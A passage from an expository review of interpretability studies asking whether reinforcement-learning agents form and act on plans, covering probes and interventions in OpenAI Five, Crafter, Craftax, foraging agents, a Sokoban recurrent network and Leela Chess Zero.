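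Raiman and colleagues tested decoders from different stages of the agent's training on 1,000 games the agent played against itself. Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The decoders for later versions also made their first correct prediction earlier. The researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

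Berner and colleagues also examined the decoders' output during the two games in which OpenAI Five beat the world champions. In the second game, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the team had approached the tower and the decoder also predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that second tower, and the decoder stopped predicting an attack on it. In the first game, two heroes attacked a tower, and the prediction that they would help destroy it rose. When enemy heroes chased them off, the prediction fell to zero, although computer-controlled creatures on the two heroes' side destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoder had therefore picked up something about the heroes' own part in the attack, not just the tower's likely fate.

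### A forecast or a plan?

The prediction could vanish because the agent dropped its plan or because the attack became less likely to succeed. Attacks often fail when a defender turns up, so anyone who knew the heroes' positions could have revised the forecast in the same way.

Results from some of the other decoders suggest that forecasting, rather than planning, explains much of what decoders can predict. They could predict which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and the agent did not plan those losses. In one scene, a decoder predicted that a hero would die, which the agent had not planned either, and the hero narrowly escaped. Another decoder predicted which side would win, but Berner and colleagues remark that even spectators who have played little can estimate who is ahead.

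Raiman and colleagues did not report how well a decoder would have done with only the agent's observations. This comparison matters more than usual because their decoders had several layers and could do some forecasting themselves. If the hidden state encoded only that five heroes were walking towards a tower, a decoder could still predict an attack on it.

The researchers had expected the hidden state to contain plans because the agent had few other ways to act consistently over long periods. But the game situation can also keep its behavior consistent. Heroes near a tower with the enemy far away will probably still be there a few seconds later, so an agent that responds afresh to each moment may continue the attack without a plan.

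Each training update traced the effects of the network's earlier internal activity back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. The updates could therefore directly teach the network to store information only if it became useful within two seconds. An intention held for 90 seconds would have to last more than 40 times as long. The network might still learn to keep an intention going from one short stretch to the next, because the agent's discount factor gave weight to rewards minutes away, and value estimates could pass information about those rewards back across many stretches.

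### From wood to a table to tools

Crafting games bear more directly on the question of intermediate resources, because nearly everything valuable in them depends on something gathered earlier. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, the player needs wood to place a table, then more wood to make a wooden pickaxe near it. The player needs the wooden pickaxe to collect stone and coal, and a stone pickaxe to collect iron. Wood, coal and iron make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Each episode takes place in a new world.

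The game has 22 achievements, and the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Collecting wood is one of them, so collecting the first piece is not evidence of foresight. The agent gets no direct reward for further pieces.

Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) first found in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* that a standard PPO agent could do well at this game without a planning component. With a larger network and better normalization, its score rose from 8.17 to 15.60 per cent. The score is a form of geometric mean of the success rates, which gives extra weight to the rarer achievements. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and trains on imagined episodes, scored 14.77 per cent with about 50 times as many parameters.

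The researchers then trained a linear probe on the PPO agent's activity to predict which achievement would come next. The probe was right 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for random guessing among 22 options. However, the median probability it gave to the correct answer was only 0.24.

There are two reasons not to read this as the agent's intention. First, the episodes came from a separately trained expert agent, so the probe predicted what a good player would do next, not what the PPO agent would do. Second, the activity came from a part of the network that receives only the current image, so it can't contain any information about the future that isn't already in the image. The image shows the nearby terrain and everything the player is carrying, and a player with some wood and a table beside it will quite likely make a tool next. The probe's success shows that the network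 has turned the image into a form from which the next achievement is fairly easy to read. Without a baseline trained on the image, we can't say how much easier this is than reading it from the image itself.

Moon and colleagues took the probe's low confidence as a weakness in the agent and tried to correct it. Their method, achievement distillation, adds a second kind of training between rounds of PPO. For each moment in the recorded episodes, the program finds the next achievement the agent unlocked. It recognizes achievements by their reward, so nobody has to name them. It then adjusts the network to make its representation of the moment and the chosen action more like its representation of that achievement. It also makes the representation of a randomly chosen moment from the same episode less like that of the achievement. The program then matches achievements that seem to be the same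 across episodes and makes their representations more alike, so that collecting wood has a similar representation in every world. The policy also receives the most recent achievement as an extra input.

| | Standard PPO agent | With achievement distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Next achievement predicted correctly | 44.9% | 73.6% |
| Median probability given to the correct answer | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| Crafter score | 15.60% | 21.79% |
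| Average reward per episode | 10.32 | 12.60 |

Training the network to predict the next achievement alone raised the score to 19.02, which was most of the gain. Pairing achievements across episodes raised it to 20.36, and the extra input accounted for the rest. The improved agent collected iron in more than 3 per cent of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3. The method also raised the score from 29.6 to 71.0 in Heist, a game in which the agent has to open three coloured locks with matching keys to reach a gem.

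The rise in the probe's accuracy is not surprising, since the researchers had trained the network to predict almost the same thing as the probe. The better scores are more interesting because they suggest that a network plays better when it represents the next subgoal clearly, although the extra training may also have helped by improving the network's representation of the game in general. The experiment changed how the agent learned but did not test whether the finished agent uses a prediction of the table when it decides to gather wood.

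### An attempt to redirect an agent's goals

If an agent uses an internal representation of its next subgoal, changing that representation should change the agent's behavior. *Searching for Goals*, an online write-up of a small research project, describes an attempt to make such a change in an agent that plays Craftax, a harder relative of Crafter. The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters, which the author trained with PPO for a billion steps.

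The author trained linear probes to predict what the agent would next achieve, gather, craft or interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation. The player's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Without this baseline, an experimenter might have reported that the network represented its future subgoals.

The probes were then used to try to steer the agent. A linear probe picks out a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to, for example, gathering iron. Pushing the activity along such directions during play did not make the agent start pursuing the corresponding goals.

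Changing the network's parameters worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for a single activity, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while discouraging large changes to the parameters. The author then copied only the most-changed parameters back into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million parameters were enough to make the original agent do as well at the new activity as the copy. When the author copied in the parameters for two activities at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

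The write-up concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and does not reason over long periods towards a replaceable goal. Each activity had its own set of parameters, though related activities such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many of them. This resembles the many separate attachments that shard theory describes. If the agent instead stored its current goal in one place and pursued it with the same general skills, changing the stored goal should redirect everything else.

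The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The failed steering is evidence against a goal stored along the directions that the probes found, but the agent might store its goal in a more complicated form. The transplanted parameters are also hard to interpret. They came from agents that had practised the new activity for millions of steps, so they may contain new habits rather than show how the original agent stored its old ones. In five repeats of the extra training with the same reward, many of the same parameters changed most each time, so their location was at least not arbitrary. But this doesn't show whether they evaluate outcomes or simply trigger actions.

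### Foragers that return to known food

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied artificial agents much as biologists study foraging animals. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a modified version of Craftax. Its grid is 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window around itself. The agent eats cows, which live in scattered patches. Eating depletes a patch, which refills slowly, so the agent has to move on and come back later. It also has to drink, sleep and avoid predators. When it dies, the next episode begins in a new arena.

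The agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. It gets no reward for exploring or for remembering where food is. The main agent had a recurrent network, which carries internal activity from step to step, and trained with PPO for three billion steps. The researchers also trained it to output its position relative to where it started, an extra task that mattered a great deal.

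Early in training, agents mostly stayed near the starting point. Later in training, when placed in a new arena, they first made widening loops out from the start and back, each in a different direction, and then began travelling fairly directly between patches they had already found. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

To find out what guided the return trips, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents, using the situation 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators, but this effect was much weaker. Together these factors explained only a modest part of the choices. The model had no separate term for distance, and a recently visited patch is probably close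 by, so some of the preference for recent patches may just reflect how near they were.

The researchers then used linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from the network's current activity. They trained the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders did better than a baseline based on the agent's average movement, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

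Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour planning-like because the agents explored systematically, weighed several features of a patch before returning to it, and carried information about their future positions. In an article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the decoding result as a strong indicator of planning. They also admit that behaviour alone hardly distinguishes planning from the alternatives, since an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule. They write that the agents plan return visits up to hundreds of steps ahead, which is further than either the decoders or the analysis of choices reached.

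The decoding result is weaker than it looks, because much about an agent's future position can be predicted from its present one. These agents slept, and so stayed still, on about 26 per cent of steps. An agent near the edge of the arena will probably be closer to the middle later, and one walking north will probably soon be further north. A stricter baseline would predict future positions from the agent's current position and direction. There is some evidence that the network held information beyond these, because the decoders for past and future positions relied on increasingly different parts of it as the interval grew. But the difference could come from memories of the route so far, combined with regular habits of movement.

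Without the extra training on position, the decoders did no better than chance at reading past or future positions. The agents performed worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns hardly changed. If a readable forecast of future position had been guiding the loops and return trips, removing it should have disrupted them. The network may still have held a forecast that a linear decoder cannot read. The worse performance suggests that some knowledge of position was useful, but this could have been knowledge of the agent's current position.

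### Containing a forecast and acting on it

Network activity may predict a future subgoal only because the agent goes there out of habit. In the first maze, a habitual agent always goes from the starting corner to the key, so any activity that identifies the corner also predicts that the agent will go to the key, even if the agent responds only to how the corner looks.

Training can also lead a network to represent future events because they help it estimate value, even if they don't help it choose actions. In OpenAI Five, the Crafter agent and the foraging agent, the same internal activity feeds both the policy and a value estimate. Information about coming rewards, including those that depend on a tower falling or a table being available, helps the network estimate value. The policy does not need that estimate to pick the next action, so a decoder that finds a coming event in the shared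 activity may have found information that only the value estimate uses.

Even a network trained only to predict recorded behaviour can learn to represent subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld, with no subgoals labelled. The researchers froze the network, ran recorded behaviour through it, and trained linear probes to identify the subgoal behind each stretch. Accuracy rose from 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent halfway through, so the network's processing had made the subgoals easier to decode. But because this test used recorded behaviour, the network's representations could not have affected where the agent went.

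A decoded prediction can affect an agent's behaviour if someone connects the two. OpenAI Five had a decoder that predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game. Hand-written scripts used this prediction to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team. In this case we know the prediction influenced the purchases, because engineers built the connection.

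To test whether training has connected a represented subgoal to the agent's actions, an experimenter has to change that subgoal and see whether the agent acts on the new one. In Crafter, for example, the experimenter could alter the internal activity of an agent that is gathering wood so that it represents a different next achievement, while leaving the screen unchanged. If the agent then left the trees to look for whatever the new achievement requires, the representation would be guiding its choice. A similar attempt in the Craftax project failed, but Bush and colleagues succeeded with their Sokoban agent.

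## Agents that form plans and act on them

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Sokoban suits research on planning because a player who looks only one move ahead soon gets stuck. The researchers found routes represented inside the agent's trained network, and when they changed those representations, the agent followed the new routes.

### Why an early push can ruin a level

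In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels with walls, four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can only push boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

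Suppose one box can reach either of two targets, while another can reach only the one in a corner. Pushing the first box into the corner earns a reward of 1 immediately but makes the reward of 10 unattainable, because the agent can't get the box out again. The agent does better by pushing the first box to the other target, even if that takes longer. To choose correctly, it has to take some account of where the second box needs to go.

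### An agent that does better when it waits

These studies use a model-free network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and other researchers introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of its three layers. It updates each square's numbers mainly from those at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network goes through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. It carries its memory over to the next move.

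If the agent has to stand still at the start of a level, the board doesn't change, but the network keeps updating its memory. Guez and colleagues found that this helps, and Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed it. With six steps of waiting, their agent solved an extra 4.7 per cent of levels. Waiting for up to 16 steps helped slightly less.

An agent that simply reacted to the sight of the board should gain nothing from extra time before it moves. The extra time helped most in levels with long solutions and in levels where an early success does harm. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in levels the agent could solve only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average when it didn't wait. Waiting also stops the agent from making a disastrous push in the first few moves, but this can't explain the whole gain, because the agent usually took more than six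 steps to place its first box anyway.

The benefit did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine to solve the level. One would expect some connection if the network searched the same way. It might search differently or use complicated rules of thumb that take several ticks to apply.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Left to itself, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The penalty is 0.1 per step, so a four-step circle loses 0.4, while finishing the level earns 10. Leaving aside the other rewards and discounting, the circle increases the expected return if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

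Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether circling gives the agent computing time. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake does the most damage, and forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. They also recorded 13,702 circles and replaced each with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 per cent of cases, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, so the circles mattered mostly because they gave it time.

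The circles could also be a flaw that training had not yet removed. There is suggestive evidence against this: a network without memory, which the researchers trained for comparison, almost never walks in circles. That network would respond the same way each time round and never get out, so its training strongly penalized circles and eliminated them. The evidence is only suggestive because the penalty is milder for a network that can get out, and a milder penalty might take longer to have an effect.

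Computing time is thus an intermediate resource for this agent, which gives up some reward to get it. This does not show that the agent walks in circles because it predicts that the time will be useful. A probe of the network's activity could hardly detect whether the agent was walking in a circle, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent this. The agent may only have learned to keep away from the boxes until it has settled on a route. Wandering at such moments would have improved its results and so increased its reward, whatever first caused the wandering.

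### Reading a route from the network

To find out whether the agent has plans, Bush and colleagues first decided what a plan might look like. The network's memory matches the board square by square, so they expected it to store information about each square separately. They looked for two things:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

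The correct labels depend on what the agent does later. If it later pushes a box right across three squares, each of the three has the label "right" for boxes until the push takes place. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels, labelled every square at every step and trained linear probes on the network's activity. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square being labelled, so each had only 160 weights. They then tested the probes on 1,000 other levels. The agent never visits most squares, so they used a score that counts all five labels equally. This prevented a probe from scoring well by always predicting "never".

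The probes that read the agent's activity did far better than baseline probes that read the raw observation. Adding a square's eight neighbours to the input improved the baseline probes a good deal but hardly helped the probes that read the agent's activity. The network had therefore already gathered the relevant information at the square itself.

This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a probe given only one square, or nine, has no information about where a distant box or target is. The comparison shows that the network had combined information from across the board, but a forecast of the agent's habits would also require that. Bush and colleagues therefore then examined how these predictions develop.

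### How the routes grow and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths had gaps, but together they often formed a solution to the level.

The network built the paths gradually, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and extended several at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. It can save a lot of time because neither search has to cover the whole distance.

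The routes also changed when they didn't work. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going along an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then along a longer one. In another, they showed a box going to one target and later to a different one, which is the change an agent would need to make in the example with the corner. Routes also changed in levels unlike any from training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

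Bush and his co-authors take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. But their evidence consists of selected examples, and a change in the arrows could have more than one cause. The network might have detected that the route was blocked, or a slower part of its computation might have overwritten a quick first estimate.

They also measured the improvement over many levels. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded arrows increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. The researchers interpret this as the plan getting better, but the match would also improve if the agent were just settling on a plan, whether good or bad. Improvement is the likelier explanation because the agent also solved more levels after waiting.

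Results from during training support the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The better the probes could decode the routes in a version, the more extra levels that version solved when it had time to wait. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, since many things about a network improve together early in training.

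### Changing the route

The probe has a direction in the network's activity for each label, given by a list of 32 numbers. Adding the numbers for "right" to the activity at a square makes the probe output "right" there. Bush and colleagues used this method to give the agent a different route, then watched where it went.

The researchers built levels that each had a short and a long solution. In one kind, all the boxes lay in a distant part of the board, and the agent could walk there by a short or a long path. In the other kind, three boxes stood next to their targets, and the agent could push the fourth along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short solution. The researchers designed 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200.

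At every step of the intervention, the researchers added the numbers for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed that point. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with numbers from probes with random weights, scaled to about the same size.

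| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random rates are above zero because almost any disturbance sometimes puts the agent on the other route. They also varied widely among the five random probes. The result for box routes in the first layer is therefore much less impressive than the other five results.

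The board stayed the same, but the agent followed the altered route and still finished the level. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because changing a forecast the agent never used would not have changed where it went. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the long route.

The intervention may instead have made part of the short route look like a wall. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall has the label "never", and the numbers for "never" may partly represent "wall". Even then, the agent would have had to find its way round an obstacle that existed only in its network's activity, so its choice would still be based on the network's internal map. But this would be a somewhat different finding from showing that the intervention gave the agent a new plan.

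Taufeeque and colleagues got more mixed results with a similar network when they tried to make the agent act differently at single moments in ordinary levels. Changing the predicted direction of a box worked in 43.7 per cent of attempts on average, and at least one of the three other directions worked in 77.8 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures for changing the agent's own predicted route were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

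The two studies probably got different results because they used different levels. The agent mostly follows its plans for the boxes, and its plan for its own route matters only when the box plans leave the next move open. In the levels that Bush and his co-authors built for the agent's route, the agent had to walk a long way before it reached any box, so the box plans left its next move open. Those levels also always had a second route that worked, whereas many changes in ordinary levels would have made the level unsolvable.

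Taufeeque and colleagues tried and failed to make the agent push a box against a wall from which the box could no longer reach a target. In an almost empty level, they imposed a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it, then switched to a simpler route as soon as they stopped intervening. An agent that blindly carried out whatever its memory contained would have behaved differently in both cases. Even so, they found very little direct evidence of search in the network's activity. They could not find several complete plans at once, or any numbers that might represent how good each plan was.

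### How the network builds a route

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled much of this gap by examining the weights. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it works like a map, and the three layers have 96 channels. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value at a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there.

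To check this, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore depends heavily on a plan it keeps from one move to the next.

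The network builds such a plan from small pieces:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece. If "push right" has a high value at one square, they raise it at the next square to the right, because that is where the box will be after the push. A reversed version works back from the target.
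3. Weaker weights connect different directions, so a path can turn a corner. Since the weights for going straight are stronger, paths tend to turn only when they can't continue.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
5. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Suppose a box has to travel six squares to the right, and each piece of path grows by one square per tick. The network would need six ticks to plan the path from the box alone, but only three if it worked from both ends. It runs three ticks before each move. The real network can extend a path by a few squares per tick, but planning a long route with several turns may still take more than three ticks, which would explain why waiting helps.

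Negative values also allow the network to discard a route. When a path runs into an obstacle, the kernels that lengthen paths pass the negative value back along it, square by square. This erases the last part of the path, so another route can replace it. The process is similar to a person going back from a dead end to the last junction, except that the network can work on several paths at once.

For example, two routes competed in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both were at first about equally strong in the network's activity, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. Removing the weights that connected the two directions left both routes active.

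Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, where the earlier push does not suppress it, and moves it to the short-term channels once the first box has passed. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that an agent stores later steps as well as its next one.

The agent prefers short routes only because they connect the box to the target sooner and so become established first. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, but the values in the path channels do not get smaller as a path gets longer. The researchers used this knowledge to get the agent to take the longer of two routes. They also strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls.

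These kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box will be after each push. The agent is still model-free in the usual sense, because its designers did not supply this model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This description depends on counting the values in the path channels as an evaluation of the routes. That evaluation is arguably rather limited, because the values only record whether a path connects and how strongly, but blocked paths do lose strength because of where they lead, and this affects what the agent does.

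The description is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. They analysed one network closely, though they found the same kinds of weights in four others they had trained independently.

### Looking ahead in chess

The best-known evidence in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone, which processes each position once and gives each legal move a probability.

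The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. Each has a single winning line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. In many of them, the player first sacrifices a piece, which only makes sense because of the moves that follow.

The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it processed the original position. In one of the middle layers, replacing the activity for the square where the third move would end had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The effect was far smaller for most other squares. The network was therefore using information stored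 at the destination of a future move to choose its current move.

They also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing a single number in this component had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent or lower. A probe correctly identified the square of the third move in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent when applied to a network with random weights.

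Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about the same probability. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it weighed the first moves partly by what they lead to. Cruz also found effects of the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh, but says he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

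Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since broken down more of the network's computation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they report that the network follows several lines of reasoning in parallel.

The most serious challenge concerns what the look-ahead contributes to the final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some mates in two, the correct move ranked first partway through, but the last layers replaced it with another. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were also present in these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed.

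The network usually replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move. Sandmann and his co-authors suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

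An agent can therefore look ahead, find the right move and still do something else. Planning requires that plans influence action, and they did here, because disturbing the look-ahead also changed the probability of the correct move. But a strong habit can outweigh a plan. In all of these puzzles, predicting the network's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer.

The chess network is also weaker evidence than Sokoban of what reward alone can produce, because it learned from the results of searches. According to Jenner and colleagues, it was trained by supervised learning to match how often a search by an earlier version had tried each move in a given position. The search had already looked ahead, and the network learned to reproduce its answers in one pass. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same kind of training for a larger network from the Leela project.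 Look-ahead in such a network is still a discovery, since nobody told it how to get the answers, but an agent rewarded only for winning would have had much less information to learn from.

### How far the findings extend

The Sokoban network was unusually well suited to this kind of planning. Its memory had the same shape as the board, and it used the same weights at every square, so what it learned about how a push moves a box in one place applied everywhere. In Sokoban, the player also sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. An agent in Crafter or in a forest of scattered food sees only its surroundings and can't predict with certainty what lies beyond them.

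Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The attempt to steer an agent in Craftax failed, so the same method may find nothing elsewhere. Researchers using it may also miss plans that take an unexpected form, because they have to decide in advance what to look for. The direction of a push was an easy guess in Sokoban, but there would be many more candidates in a world with dozens of objects and uses for them.

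More recent work has built on these findings. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks that carry memory from step to step, varying the number of layers per step at a fixed computing budget. Among the smallest networks, those with two or four layers solved about 92 per cent of the test levels after 50 million steps of training, while those with one or eight solved about 86 per cent. Other settings changed along with the number of layers, but the result fits the idea that a network can spread its planning over several moves instead of completing it before each one. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes policies that repeat the same block of computation before acting, and whose designers did not prescribe a planning method.

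*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* moves away from grids, to networks that drive simulated cars.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether changing a driving network's internal predictions of where nearby vehicles would go also changed the car's intended path. It often did, and correcting a wrong prediction often restored a sensible path. One of the networks, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted its route about as readily as its speed. In some scenes, however, the intended path stayed close to the recorded one even though the predictions were imperfect. The experiments show that these networks use forecasts of other cars, which is part of planning, but they don't show that the networks compare several courses of action.

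None of these agents had to fetch a tool, though their tasks can require steps that serve a later goal. A Sokoban agent may have to take one box into account when moving another, and a chess player may give up a piece to win the game. But no one has yet shown by intervention that an agent picks up a key or gathers wood because of a plan to use them.

### How reward can produce planning

Training by trial and error can produce an agent that plans, even though it only makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Training changes the network's weights, which determine both which action the network takes and how it computes that action. If a way of computing actions, such as planning, leads to more reward, training will tend to strengthen it.

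In Sokoban, a general method has a great advantage over memorized solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 levels with a median solution length of 30 steps. Memorizing the solutions would mean storing about 27 million moves in a network with 1.29 million weights, and would not help with a new level. A small set of weights that extends a path by one square works anywhere on the board in every level.

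Such weights could arise by chance. If a random variation makes the network slightly more likely to keep pushing a box in the same direction when a target lies ahead, the agent reaches targets a little more often, and training strengthens the variation. Once short paths work, a change that lets them turn a corner becomes useful, and then a change that stops them at walls. Nobody has traced these steps in a real network, so this order is only plausible. But the five independently trained networks arrived at similar weights, which suggests that the outcome does not depend on one very lucky start.

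Training rewards the agent for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, never for having a plan. Planning persists because it leads to more of both. It therefore arises in the same way as a habit or a learned chain of subgoals, although the trained agent chooses its moves differently.

Planning may also become less important as training goes on. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps. After that, the benefit kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones. They suggest that the agent may have learned better rules of thumb for the easier levels, and so had less need to work out a route.
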